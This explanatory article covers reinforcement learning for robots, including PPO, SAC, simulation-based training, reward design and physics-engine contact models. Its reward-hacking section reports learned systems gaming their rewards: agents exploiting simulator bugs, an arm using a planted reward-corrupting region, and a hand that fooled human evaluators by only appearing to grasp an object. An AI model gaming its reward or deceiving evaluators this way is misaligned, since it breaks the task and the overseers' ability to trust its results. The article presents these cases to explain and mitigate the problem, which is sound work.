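# Reinforcement learning and robotics: simulation, data and the difficulty of verification

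## Why robot control came later than image classification and text generation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical score of how well it has done. Robotics is the engineering of machines that sense their surroundings and move about in them. Researchers have combined the two for more than thirty years, because an engineer who can't specify how each joint should move for a machine to cross rubble can still tell whether it fell over. Even so, software that labels photographs or writes prose came into general use well before robots that can handle a wide range of physical work. The first reason is the data each method of learning needs.

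### Learning from labels and learning from reward

Most image classifiers learn from examples that people have already marked with the right answer, a method called supervised learning. To build a classifier that detects faces, for example, engineers collect photographs, and people mark each one "face" or "no face". Each photograph is an input, its mark is the label, and the marked collection is a fixed data set. A training algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its outputs agree with the labels, and the engineers then measure its accuracy on photographs they held back from training.

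If an image classifier mislabels one photograph in a test set, the next photograph stays the same. *Reinforcement Learning in Robotics*, a survey by Kober, Bagnell and Peters (2013), describes supervised learning as built for a world in which "every decision has no effect on the future examples considered". This is true of a stored test set, but not of every use of a classifier, since people who send spam rewrite their messages to get past filters.

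A robot that learns by reinforcement has no labels or fixed data set. In 1991, Mahadevan and Connell of IBM described OBELIX, a three-wheeled robot twelve inches across that learned to push cardboard boxes over a laboratory floor. The robot is simple enough to illustrate every term the field still uses.

The *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. OBELIX had eight sonar units, each of which detected whether something stood between 9 and 18 inches away and whether something stood between 18 and 30. An infrared detector switched on when an object was right against the front, and a check on the motor current showed when the robot was stuck. Together these gave 18 yes-or-no signals, and Mahadevan and Connell treated the 2¹⁸ possible combinations, about a quarter of a million, as the states. Strictly, sensor readings are an *observation*, which may leave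 out part of the state. For example, a box standing square to the robot and a box at a slight angle can produce the same 18 signals. Kober and colleagues describe this as a common difficulty in robotics, where very different states may look alike and the robot has to estimate its true state from noisy sensors.

An *action* is something the robot can do at each step. OBELIX had five: go forward, or turn left or right by 22 or 45 degrees.

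The *reward* is a number that the learner receives for its behaviour and that training is meant to maximise. While OBELIX was looking for a box, it received +3 if it moved forward and the near sonar signals at the front came on, −1 if it moved forward and they stayed off, and 0 otherwise. While it was pushing, it received +1 for each step forward with the box against its front and −3 for losing the box. A reward scores only the action taken, so the robot got no information about the other four actions available to it. A label gives more information because it identifies the correct answer, which also shows that all the others are wrong.

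A *policy* is the function that maps a robot's observations to its next action. OBELIX's policy picked one of five actions in each of its quarter of a million states. In current robots, the policy is usually a neural network. A *rollout* is one run of a policy from a starting state to the end of an attempt, for instance from first contact with a box until the box jams against a wall.

The standard mathematical frame for all this is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. The word "Markov" stands for an assumption: the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, and the earlier history adds nothing. Kober and colleagues grant that a robot can usually offer only an approximate version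 of such a state, and that many methods work well regardless. The learner's task is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward,

J = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …],

where E denotes an average over everything that chance might bring and γ, the *discount factor*, is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. The discount factor sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.9 a reward of 3 that lies ten steps ahead contributes about 1.05 to the total; at γ = 0.5 it contributes about 0.003, and a policy trained with that setting gains almost nothing by crossing the room to reach a box. Kober and colleagues call such policies "myopic and greedy", and they note that engineers have to tune the factor by hand.

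Optimal control, a much older engineering theory, has the same objective as reinforcement learning but assumes that the designer already knows how each action changes the state. Reinforcement learning doesn't need that knowledge because it learns from measured experience. This is its main advantage for a machine whose wheels slip by an unknown amount, but it also means that someone has to collect the experience.

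### The closed loop

A cardboard box rotates unless the force on it passes through the right point. If OBELIX pushes a little to the left, the box turns, the front sonars return a different pattern, and the policy must choose its next action in a state that its last push created. A second bad choice loses the box altogether. In a *closed loop* like this, the policy's actions change the world and so determine its next inputs. Mahadevan and Connell therefore kept the pushing behaviour active for five time steps after contact broke, because switching it off immediately would have left the robot no chance to correct its error.

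Mistakes therefore do more harm in a controller than in a classifier. A face detector that is right 99 times in 100 makes, on average, one error over a hundred photographs, and that error doesn't affect the other answers. A controller that picks a good action 99 times in 100 has only about a 37% chance of getting through a hundred steps without a bad one, if its errors are independent. Errors are seldom independent, because a bad action tends to put the robot in an unfamiliar state, where the next action is more likely to be bad too. Engineers also cannot collect a single data set and stop, because the robot reaches different states as the policy changes during training, and data collected under last week's policy may include few of the states that this week's policy reaches.

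A language model learns mostly as a classifier does, from a fixed body of text in which the next word serves as the label. When it writes, however, each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next, so it can build on its own mistakes, as a robot can. But the model gets back exactly the word it produced, and a bad paragraph can be discarded. A robot's next input depends on how physical conditions, such as friction, a worn tyre or a rotating box, changed the effect of its motor command.

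### The idea that AI advances in stages

The order in which these technologies reached the public has encouraged people to see them as stages. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, described four stages at his company's annual conference in March 2025 (transcript in Rev, *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*, 2025). The first was perception AI, meaning computer vision and speech recognition, which he placed about ten years earlier. Generative AI, which turns text into images or images into text, had taken up the previous five years. The third stage was agentic AI, meaning systems that reason, plan and use tools. He said the next stage, physical AI, would understand friction, inertia and cause and effect, and would make general robots possible.

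Huang's company sells the hardware for that last stage. He told the audience that each wave "opens up new market opportunities for all of us" and that robotics could well become the largest industry of all. Five months later, Smith (2025) reported in *Nvidia's new $3,500 'brain'* that Nvidia had launched Jetson Thor, a $3,499 computer that fits inside a robot. The summary at the top of NVIDIA's (2026) transcript of the following year's keynote listed physical AI among the workloads driving the company's growth. This commercial interest is a good reason to check the sequence against the record, though it does not make the sequence wrong.

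An older observation seems to support him. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that teaching a machine to see and move as well as a one-year-old child was hard and perhaps impossible. He argued that sight and movement feel effortless to people because animals have had hundreds of millions of years to evolve the enormous machinery behind them, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and shallow. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, notes that machines could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but matched people at marking out the objects in a photograph only in the 2010s. Erdil's general claim, milder than Moravec's, is that how hard people find a task is at best weakly related to how hard it is for a machine.

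In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology in January 2026, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has ever tested the paradox and that the apparent pattern comes from the choice of examples. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as playing tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Researchers find these tasks uninteresting, so discussion narrows to the tasks on which people and machines differ, and an inverse relation is bound to appear among those. He also points out that vision was a standard example of a "hard" skill until deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) transformed object recognition around 2012. The scientific ideas behind that advance mostly existed before Moravec published, but researchers lacked the use of graphics processors to run them.

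Narayanan's argument does not change the fact that Moravec grouped perception and mobility together as skills that machines lack, while Huang's scheme puts them at opposite ends. Sight and movement are both ancient, so evolutionary age cannot explain why machines acquired sight around 2012 and are still acquiring movement. The explanation has to involve a difference between seeing and moving, and the closed loop is an obvious candidate.

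### What came late, and what did not

Huang's sequence also places reinforcement learning too late. In the keynote, he introduces it at the agentic stage, as a breakthrough of "the last couple of years" that taught language models to reason, and calls it a "robotic approach". Robots used it much earlier. OBELIX was pushing boxes two decades before the advance in object recognition, and Kober and colleagues list a robot arm that learned to fit a peg into a hole (1994), a humanoid that learned to balance a pole (1996) and a helicopter at Carnegie Mellon University that learned to fly steadily (2001). DeepMind also used reinforcement learning as part of the training for AlphaGo, a program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, more than six years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

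The early robots learned only narrow tasks, however. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Robotics by Exploiting the Subsumption Architecture*, Mahadevan and Connell reported that the robot OBELIX spent only 27 or 35 of 2,000 steps pushing a box, depending on the learning method, when it learned the task as a whole. When they split the task into finding, pushing and getting unstuck, each with its own reward, the figures rose to 65 and 72. They admitted these were low and partly blamed sonar, which detects boxes badly. They traced the slow learning to rewards that came too rarely. A hand-written program still found boxes better than the learned one.

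Neural networks later let reinforcement learning handle camera images and many joints, but much of that work did not use physical robots. Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2021) observed that a large share of it dealt with video games and simulated control, which lack the constraints of real environments. Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, graded published systems on a scale from 0, for work tested only in simulation, to 5, for commercial products. Learned walking controllers had already reached products from makers of four-legged robots, including Boston Dynamics, and a learned policy had flown racing drones at champion level in 2023. Picking up and placing varied objects was less mature, and city driving with the method was still limited to simulation or strictly confined cases. Robot control therefore came later in general capability and wide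 deployment, though not in its invention, and this description fits walking much less well than handling objects.

Researchers give three reasons for the delay. First, robots have no web-scale record of actions to learn from. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with language modelling, where data costs orders of magnitude less. Second, trials on hardware are slow and expensive, and Kober and colleagues add that they are hard to repeat because a table-tennis robot can never return to exactly the same starting state. Third, failures have physical consequences, so As and colleagues consider learning from scratch on a real robot highly unsafe as well as time-consuming.

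The uneven progress that Tang and colleagues found gives some indication of how these reasons compare. The more mature systems were often for walking and navigation, and had trained in simulation, where a fall does no damage and the physics of these tasks is relatively easy to reproduce. Walking robots advanced considerably without a web-scale record of actions, which suggests that the difficulty of running physical trials was their main obstacle. Simulation helped less with handling varied objects. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their grades are rough, because many of the papers they relied on described only a single real-world trial.

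## How reinforcement learning trains a controller

A computer could list all of OBELIX's states, but not those of a walking robot, whose joint angles and speeds vary continuously. Engineers therefore use a neural network as the walking robot's policy. The network's behaviour depends on its parameters, many thousands of adjustable numbers written together as θ. Training adjusts θ to increase J, the expected discounted reward.

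The obstacle is that J depends on the robot's physics as well as on θ. An engineer can calculate how a small change in θ alters the network's output, but rarely has a usable equation for how that output affects the robot's next hundred steps, which also depend on friction, motors and the ground. Policy-gradient methods avoid the need for such an equation by having the robot try actions and measuring the results.

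### The policy gradient

A policy trained this way outputs probabilities. For a robot joint, the network usually gives the centre of a bell curve, and the program draws the command from that curve. Without this randomness, the robot would always do the same thing in the same state and never discover a better alternative.

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the usual estimate of the direction in which to move θ:

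g = E[∇θ log πθ(a | s) · A].

Here πθ(a | s) is the probability that the policy assigns to action a in state s, and ∇θ log πθ(a | s) is the direction of change in the parameters that makes that action more likely. A is the *advantage*, which is the total reward that followed the action minus a *baseline*, the total expected from that state. The update makes the action more likely if the robot did better than expected (A is positive) and less likely if it did worse (A is negative). The formula has no term describing the physics, which affects the update only through the rewards that the robot collected.

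As an example of one update, suppose a policy chooses between left and right and has one adjustable number, a preference, for each. It turns preferences into probabilities by raising e to the power of each and dividing by the sum of the results. Both preferences start at 0, so each action has probability 0.5. The robot goes left and receives a reward of 1. The baseline is 0.5, so the advantage is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. For this policy, the gradient of log π(left) is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the left preference and −0.5 for the right one. With a learning rate of 1, the left preference rises by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the right one falls by 0.25. The new probability of going left is e^0.25 / (e^0.25 + e^−0.25), or about 0.62.

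If the reward had been 0, the advantage would have been −0.5 and the probability would have dropped to about 0.38. Without the baseline, a reward of 0 would have left the probability unchanged, and the robot would have learned only from its successes. In practice, a second neural network, called the *critic*, learns to predict the baseline for each state.

The estimate is very noisy because the robot may have received its reward by luck, and in a long rollout the update credits every action that came before a good result, including the clumsy ones. Only averaging over many trials separates the actions that helped from those that merely came before the reward. This is the main reason reinforcement learning needs so much experience.

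### PPO and the cost of fresh data

An obvious way to save trials is to update several times on the same batch of experience. With the plain policy gradient this tends to go wrong, because each further pass relies on advantages measured under a policy that no longer exists. Schulman and colleagues found that it often led to destructively large changes. Their remedy, *proximal policy optimisation* or PPO, compares the new probability of each action with the old one:

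ρ = πθ(a | s) / πold(a | s).

The algorithm then maximises

E[min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)],

where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits and ε is typically 0.2. In the left-or-right example, ρ after one update is 0.62 / 0.5, or about 1.24. That is already past the limit of 1.2, so the objective stays at 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 however much more likely the action becomes, and a second pass over the same trial leaves the policy alone. Without the limit, a second pass would push the probability above 0.7 on the evidence of a single trial. The rule is lopsided on purpose. If an update has made a bad action more likely, the clipping does not apply and the full penalty remains.

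Schulman and colleagues compared the variants on seven simulated robot tasks, training for a million steps on each. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, PPO with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. The same method without clipping averaged −0.39, largely because it did very badly on one task.

PPO uses each batch of data for a few passes and then discards it, because the policy has changed since the data was collected. Researchers call such methods *on-policy*. They are stable and easy to run on many simulated robots at once, and Tang and colleagues found in their survey that these methods predominate in walking and navigation. On a physical robot, however, collecting each batch that will be discarded causes hours of wear.

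### SAC and the reuse of old data

*Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes *soft actor-critic* (SAC), a method that stores every step as a record of four items: the state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′. SAC keeps these records in a *replay pool* and draws from it at random throughout training.

Old records remain usable because SAC learns something different from them. Its critic estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward after taking action a in state s. Training pulls this estimate towards

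r + γ[Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′ | s′)],

where a′ is an action that the *current* policy would choose in s′. The stored part, that this motor command in this state led to this reward and this next state, stays true whichever policy issued the command. Only a′ has to be up to date, and the computer can generate that without moving the robot. The policy then shifts towards actions to which the critic gives high values.

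The term with α is a bonus for *entropy*, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices. For two actions, the entropy is 0.69 at even odds, 0.66 after the update worked above, and 0.06 when one action has a probability of 99%. A policy loses the bonus if it settles early on one action, so it keeps trying alternatives for longer. Setting α by hand proved difficult, and the 2018 version adjusts it automatically.

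Reuse made it possible to train a legged robot without a simulator. Haarnoja and colleagues trained a Minitaur, a small four-legged robot with eight motors, to walk on a flat floor. Training took roughly two hours, or 160,000 time steps over about 400 attempts, and people had to pick the robot up when it fell or strayed too far. Although it had trained only on the flat floor, the robot could also walk up and down a slope, push through wooden blocks and descend steps. The team also trained a three-fingered robot hand to turn a valve. This took 3 hours when the program was given the valve's position, compared with 7.4 hours in earlier work with PPO. When the hand had to find the position from camera images, learning took 20 hours.

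The drawback is that training is less stable. The critic's estimates are least reliable for actions that the robot has seldom tried, and the policy shifts towards actions that the critic overrates. SAC therefore trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates. *XMimic and XSoma* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) reports a related failure in simulated walking. At first, all the simulated robots added random noise to their actions while gathering data, so the replay pool held no examples of the policy acting without noise. After about 45 minutes of training, the noise-free policy sank into a crouch and fell in up to 61% of test episodes. Removing the noise from half of the robots fixed the problem.

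### Teaching a robot to walk in 20 minutes

Wasting simulated steps matters less when they take almost no computing time. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train ANYmal, a four-legged robot, to cross slopes, stairs and rubble, running the whole process on a single workstation graphics processor.

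Fifty times a second, the policy receives the speed and rotation of the robot's body, the direction of gravity, the position and speed of each joint, its own previous action, and 108 height measurements of the surrounding ground. Its action is a target position for each joint, which a simple conventional controller turns into motor torque.

The reward is a weighted sum of nine terms. Two reward the robot for matching a commanded speed and turning rate. Six penalize bouncing, rolling or pitching, violent joint movement, high torque, abrupt changes of target, and knocking the legs against things. The ninth rewards longer steps, which Rudin and colleagues added because the result looks better.

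The speed term shows why such a reward is easy to learn from. It equals exp(−d² / 0.25), where d is the gap between commanded and actual speed in metres per second. If the command is 1 metre per second, a robot that stands still receives 0.02, one that moves at half speed receives 0.37, and one that reaches 0.9 metres per second receives 0.96. Because every step towards the commanded speed raises the reward, the algorithm can learn from even a small first movement forward. A reward that increases with partial progress like this is called a *shaped reward*.

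Training also starts on easy ground. Each simulated robot has a difficulty level. A robot that walks off the edge of its patch of terrain moves up a level, and one that covers less than half the commanded distance moves down. The steps in the terrain grow from 5 to 20 centimetres as the difficulty increases.

The team simulated 4,096 robots at once. Each robot took 24 steps, and PPO used the resulting batch of 98,304 steps to update the policy. After 1,500 updates, which took under 20 minutes, the simulated robot climbed 20-centimetre stairs almost every time. Earlier comparable controllers that use terrain measurements took 82 to 120 hours to train. The policy also worked on the physical robot, with its top speed reduced.

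The robots took 1,500 × 98,304, or about 147 million, steps in total. At 50 steps a second, a single robot would need 34 days of continuous walking to take that many. Each of the 4,096 robots walked for only 12 minutes. The speed therefore came from the number of robots, as the simulation did not run faster than real time for any one of them.

Adding robots helps only up to a point. If the batch stays the same size, more robots means fewer consecutive steps from each. Rudin and colleagues found that learning suffered when they followed each robot for less than about half a second, because the effects of an action had no time to appear.

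Companies quote larger figures. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, claimed "years of simulated demonstrations in a few hours". It also reports that the start-up Skild trained a controller for four-legged robots on the equivalent of 1,000 years of experience, roughly ten thousand times as much as Rudin's team used. The Minitaur, by contrast, learned from fewer steps than two of Rudin's batches contain. Its task was easier, since it only had to move forward on a flat floor, but the gap gives an idea of how much experience an on-policy method uses when experience is easy to collect.

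Later work combined the two approaches by reusing data from a fast simulator. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained humanoids on one consumer graphics card with FastSAC, a tuned version of SAC. Simulating rough ground is slow, so extra updates on stored data took less time than new simulation steps, and FastSAC learned much faster than PPO on the same tasks. The team also cut the reward to fewer than ten terms, where 20 or more had been common for humanoids, and then ran the controllers on real robots.

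The fastest published result is XSoma, the walking program of Bohlinger and Peters. It brought a simulated humanoid to a standard performance target on rough ground in 0.77 minutes on four data-centre processors, or 2.5 minutes on one. XSoma first trains a world model, a neural network that predicts how the robot's body will respond to an action. It then runs the policy inside that network for about one second at a time. Because the whole chain is a known mathematical function, the program can calculate directly how each action should change to raise the reward, whereas the plain policy gradient estimates this from noisy trials. XSoma needed an eighth as many simulator steps as FastSAC and was 3.8 times faster on equal hardware. The times exclude start-up and compilation, which take from 20 seconds to about 3 minutes. Bohlinger and Peters have not yet tried the policy on a physical robot.

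### Why sparse rewards fail

Rewards for walking are easy to shape because speed is easy to measure and even a small increase can be rewarded. For many other tasks, the only obvious thing to reward is completion. A reward given only on completion is called a *sparse reward*.

If every trial ends with a reward of 0, the baseline and every advantage are also 0, so the estimated policy gradient is 0 and the policy does not change. It keeps acting at random until it succeeds by accident. Suppose random attempts succeed once in a million and each takes 10 seconds. One robot then needs 10 million seconds, about 116 days, for one expected success, and still has a 37% chance of having had none by then. 4,096 simulated robots running in real time make the same number of attempts in about 41 minutes.

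Simulation shortens the search, but adding stages to a task lowers the odds of success much faster than processors improve. If a random policy gets through each stage once in a hundred tries, it completes a three-stage task once in a million tries and a four-stage task once in a hundred million. For the four-stage task, the 4,096 robots would need almost three days to produce one success, and the single robot would need about 32 years. The learner would then have only that success to work from.

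In the standard example, from *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues, 2017), a simulated five-fingered hand with 24 joints had to pick up a hammer and drive a nail fully into a board. The researchers moved the nail between attempts and gave it enough friction to resist a weak blow. The same hand also had to carry a ball to a target, unlatch and open a door, and turn a pen to a given angle. For each task, they tried reinforcement learning with a sparse reward, with a shaped reward, and with a sparse reward plus 25 demonstrations.

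The table gives the robot time each set-up needed to reach a 90% success rate. The hours are simulated because the experiments used no physical hand.

| Task | Sparse reward | Shaped reward | Sparse reward and 25 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer a nail | never learned | 50 hours | 6.1 hours |
| Carry a ball | never learned | 98 hours | 5.8 hours |
| Open a door | never learned | 16 hours | 4.7 hours |
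| Turn a pen | 322 hours | 96 hours | 3.3 hours |

The results from the pen task support the explanation. The pen started in the hand, so random finger movements sometimes turned it to the right angle, and this was the only task the controller learned from the sparse reward. In the other three tasks, random movement never succeeded.

Fifty hours of training with the shaped reward amounts to about 90,000 attempts at hammering. The 25 demonstrations, which people recorded in virtual reality with a sensor glove, reduced this to 11,000. A policy that only imitated the demonstrations could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it near the nail. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore started reinforcement learning from that policy and kept pulling it towards the demonstrations, less strongly as training went on. Imitation produced the first successes, which the sparse reward could then reinforce.

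### What shaping costs

Rajeswaran and colleagues describe shaping the hammer reward as careful and laborious work, and it must be repeated for each task. Policies trained on shaped rewards gripped the hammer in ways that no person would, and a policy trained to carry one ball performed poorly when the ball's size or weight changed. Policies trained with demonstrations moved more naturally and performed better under such changes.

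Understanding AI attributes the strange grip partly to the simulator, which could not model friction perfectly. Rajeswaran and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of turning a person's sense of how to hammer into a formula. Their results favour the second explanation, because the demonstrations succeeded with an ordinary grip in the same simulator, though imperfect friction may still have let the awkward grip work.

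Reinforcement learning's uneven success at handling objects also reflects its need for a detailed reward. Tang and colleagues found that training in simulation had succeeded for handling tasks where engineers could write such a reward in advance, such as grasping or assembly.

### When the reward is not the intention

A reward stands in for what the engineer wants. An engineer may reward speed to get a robot to walk, or reward a sensor reading to get the event that the sensor is meant to detect. Training changes the policy in whatever way raises the reward, so where the reward doesn't match the engineer's intention, more training tends to move the robot's behaviour further from that intention. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this *reward hacking* and gives the example of a robot that learns to trigger a sensor without doing the task. It also cites a formal definition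 by Skalse and colleagues, under which a reward function is hackable if optimising it can lower the true reward, the one the designer would have written with perfect foresight. According to the textbook, most practical reward functions are hackable to some degree by that definition.

Mild cases are routine. The policies that Rudin and colleagues trained often dragged a leg, which none of the nine reward terms directly addressed, or carried the body too high or too low. The team adjusted the reward weights until this stopped. A reward usually leaves much of the robot's behaviour unspecified, and the behaviour it learns can depend on the algorithm. *FastTD3* (2025) reports that PPO and the FastTD3 algorithm learned notably different gaits for simulated humanoids from the same reward function.

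A simulator adds loopholes of its own, because its physics is only approximate. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of learning systems that did something their designers had not foreseen. In one, from a simulated game of hide-and-seek built by OpenAI, hiders learned to barricade themselves behind boxes and walls. The seekers eventually got in by climbing on top of a box and "surfing" it over to the shelter. The program moved each player by applying a force directly to its body, whether or not it was touching the floor, so a seeker that held on to the box beneath it carried the box along. A real robot cannot do this, since its feet would push the box backwards as hard as its arms pulled it forwards. The reward for finding hiders was what the designers meant, but the physics contained an error, and a policy that relies on such an error is useless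 on hardware.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) studies the problem with a deliberately planted loophole. A simulated arm had to reach a target, but one small region of its workspace gave a large bonus, as if the arm were holding down a button that corrupted its reward sensor. Random movement was very unlikely to reveal the bonus. A standard learning algorithm still found it consistently once a target happened to lie inside the region, and from then on the arm did worse at reaching targets than one trained without the bonus. A robot can therefore learn to exploit a loophole that it would rarely find by chance, if ordinary work on the task leads it there once.

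### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy, which the textbook recommends, is to log the real measure of the task separately from the reward. A reward that rises while the real measure stays flat is the clearest sign of a loophole. This works when the real measure is easy to compute, but in that case the engineer could often have included it in the reward from the start.

The study with the planted bonus tested a learning algorithm that screens new experience and does not learn from steps that look like reward hacking. This defence worked, although on a simulated running robot its average result was slightly below that of a learner with no loophole to exploit. The difference was within the margin of error, and probably arose because the screen sometimes rejected legitimate experience.

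Other remedies replace the handwritten formula with a *learned reward*. One approach looks for a reward function that would give demonstrated behaviour a high score. Many functions usually fit the same demonstrations, and they can give different rewards in situations that no demonstration covered, which are the ones an exploring robot gets into.

Another approach asks people to compare. A person watches two short clips of the robot and picks the better one, and a neural network learns to give each clip a score R such that

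P(first clip preferred) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

This formula turned preferences into probabilities in the left-or-right example. A score gap of 0.5 predicts that people will pick the higher-scoring clip about 62% of the time. The learned score then serves as the reward. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used about 900 such comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, a movement that is easy to recognise but very hard to describe in a formula.

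But people can judge only what they see. In the same line of work, OpenAI described a simulated hand that was meant to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The evaluators approved, and training reinforced the trick. The researchers could fix this only because someone noticed it. They added lines to the scene that made depth easier to judge.

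For physical robots, the most practical option is often a *success detector*, a classifier that predicts from a camera image whether the task is done, so that a person doesn't have to score every attempt. But real successes are rare early in training, and false ones can outnumber them. If a policy succeeds once in a thousand attempts, and the detector recognises every success but also passes 1% of failures, then 100,000 attempts will produce 100 real successes and about 1,000 false ones. Roughly nine rewards in ten will go to failures. A detector that is 99% accurate on a fixed set of photographs, which is good by ordinary standards, can therefore still teach the robot the wrong thing. Its accuracy will not stay at 99% either, because training moves the robot towards scenes that the detector wrongly classifies as successes.

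Engineers can collect those scenes, label them and retrain the detector, but the policy can then adapt to the new detector, so they have to repeat the check. Even a detector that made no mistakes would determine only which outcomes earn reward. A policy can earn that reward throughout training while learning a goal that differs from the intended one in situations outside training.

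## What simulators compute and what they get wrong

The ANYmal robots that learned to climb stairs in 20 minutes trained in a *physics simulator*, a program that computes how bodies move and touch under forces. Their policy learned everything it knew about weight, friction and impact from that program, so it learned the program's errors too. Most robot simulators treat the robot and its surroundings as rigid bodies, which never bend, and repeat the same calculation for each time step of a few milliseconds.

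### One time step

A falling block illustrates the calculation. The block has a mass of 1 kilogram and is moving down at 1 metre per second, with its underside 2 millimetres above the floor. Each simulation step lasts 5 milliseconds. The equations below follow *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026).

The step starts from the positions q, the velocities q̇ and the motor torques u. For a robot, q includes the joint angles, and u results from the policy's action. The program solves Newton's law for the whole mechanism:

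M q̈ + b = u + Jᵀf.

Here q̈ is the acceleration, M describes how the mechanism's mass resists acceleration, and b combines gravity and the effects of rotation. The contact forces are f, and Jᵀ converts them into their effect on each joint. The program hasn't computed f yet, so it leaves f out and calculates the *free acceleration*, M⁻¹(u − b). The block has no motors, so its free acceleration is gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared downwards.

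The next step is collision detection. For each pair of bodies that are close together, the program finds a point on each surface, the distance between these points (negative if the bodies overlap) and the direction in which the bodies would push each other apart. The block is still 2 millimetres above the floor, so a program that checks only for overlap finds no contact, and the next stage, which computes contact and friction forces, has none to compute.

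Finally, the program advances the state. Most simulators update the velocity first and use the new velocity to update the position:

q̇⁺ = q̇ + q̈Δt

q⁺ = q + q̇⁺Δt,

where Δt is the step size and ⁺ marks a new value. The block speeds up to 1.049 metres per second and moves 5.2 millimetres, which leaves it 3.2 millimetres inside the floor.

Collision detection finds the overlap one step later. Gravity alone would now bring the block to 1.098 metres per second, and the contact force has to cancel that speed within 5 milliseconds. This takes about 220 newtons, 22 times the block's weight. The block stops but stays inside the floor until a further correction pushes it out. Steps of 1 millisecond would keep the overlap to about 1 millimetre but require five times as many calculations.

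*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) explains that simulated bodies can overlap by roughly speed times step size when an engine only prevents bodies already in contact from moving closer together. An engine can instead require that the bodies be apart at their next positions. The research simulator Dojo does this. When its developers dropped a simulated humanoid, the feet stayed above the floor in Dojo but sank into it by tens of millimetres in MuJoCo, a widely used engine.

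Step size matters most when a hand is holding something. Abuelsamen describes an older test in which MuJoCo's developers closed a simulated hand around a capsule and found the longest time step at which the hand could keep its grip in each of four engines. These limits ranged from tens of microseconds to milliseconds, a factor of 500. MuJoCo worked with the longest steps, but its own developers ran the comparison, and they conceded that engines built for games might do better with tuning.

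Collision detection also introduces errors. Engines often replace a detailed shape with its convex hull, the shape it would have if tightly wrapped, because hulls are quick to check. The hull of a cup is closed at the top, so a simulated finger can't reach inside. In a study cited by Beker and colleagues, none of eight methods for generating contact points gave correct results in every test.

### How engines approximate contact and friction

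Real contact forces come from atoms repelling each other and from microscopic ridges that stick, bend and interlock. Simulating these for a whole robot would take too much computation, so physics engines reproduce only their two visible effects: solid bodies do not pass through each other, and surfaces that rub together lose energy.

An ideal model of the block on the floor expresses the first effect in three conditions:

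fₙ ≥ 0, vₙ ≥ 0, fₙ · vₙ = 0.

The floor can only push the block, so the force fₙ is never negative. The block cannot enter the floor, so its upward speed vₙ is never negative. The product fₙvₙ must also be zero, so the floor stops pushing as soon as the block rises. This is called a *complementarity* condition, and it means the engineer doesn't have to specify in advance which contacts will hold.

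The friction force fₜ is at most μfₙ, where fₙ is the force pressing the surfaces together and μ is the friction coefficient. With μ = 0.5, friction can hold the resting block against a sideways push of up to 4.9 newtons. A push of 3 newtons doesn't move the block, but a push of 6 newtons makes it slide, and the 1.1 newtons above the limit accelerate it.

The motion of a single block is easy to compute, but a hand holding a cup has many contacts, and a force at any of them changes the motion at the others. The exact equations can then have several solutions, and for a rod sliding on rough ground they sometimes have none. Physics engines therefore solve a simpler approximation of the problem, and they differ in which parts of the physics they sacrifice.

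PhysX, Nvidia's engine, and Bullet replace the circular limit on friction with a polygon, which makes surfaces grip better in some directions than in others. MuJoCo and Drake keep the circle but allow contact forces between bodies that aren't touching. As a result, a sliding object rides above the surface by about Δt · μ · v, where Δt is the time step, μ is the coefficient of friction and v is the sliding speed. At 1 metre per second, with μ = 0.5 and steps of 5 milliseconds, the gap is 2.5 millimetres. RaiSim corrects this, but *Contact Models in Robotics* (2023) shows that the correction breaks the rule that friction should remove as much energy as it can.

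MuJoCo's contacts are also slightly soft. A resting object sinks in until the contact force supports its weight, and the depth depends on a stiffness the user chooses. Abuelsamen found no paper on robot hands that reported how deep a fingertip sinks into the object it grips, although Nvidia publishes code that calculates penetration depth for assembly tasks.

### The main engines in 2026

Google DeepMind's MuJoCo runs on CPUs and has two versions for GPUs, MJX and the newer MuJoCo Warp. Isaac Lab is Nvidia's framework for robot learning and has traditionally used PhysX. Genesis is an open-source engine that combines a rigid-body solver with five solvers for soft materials and particles.

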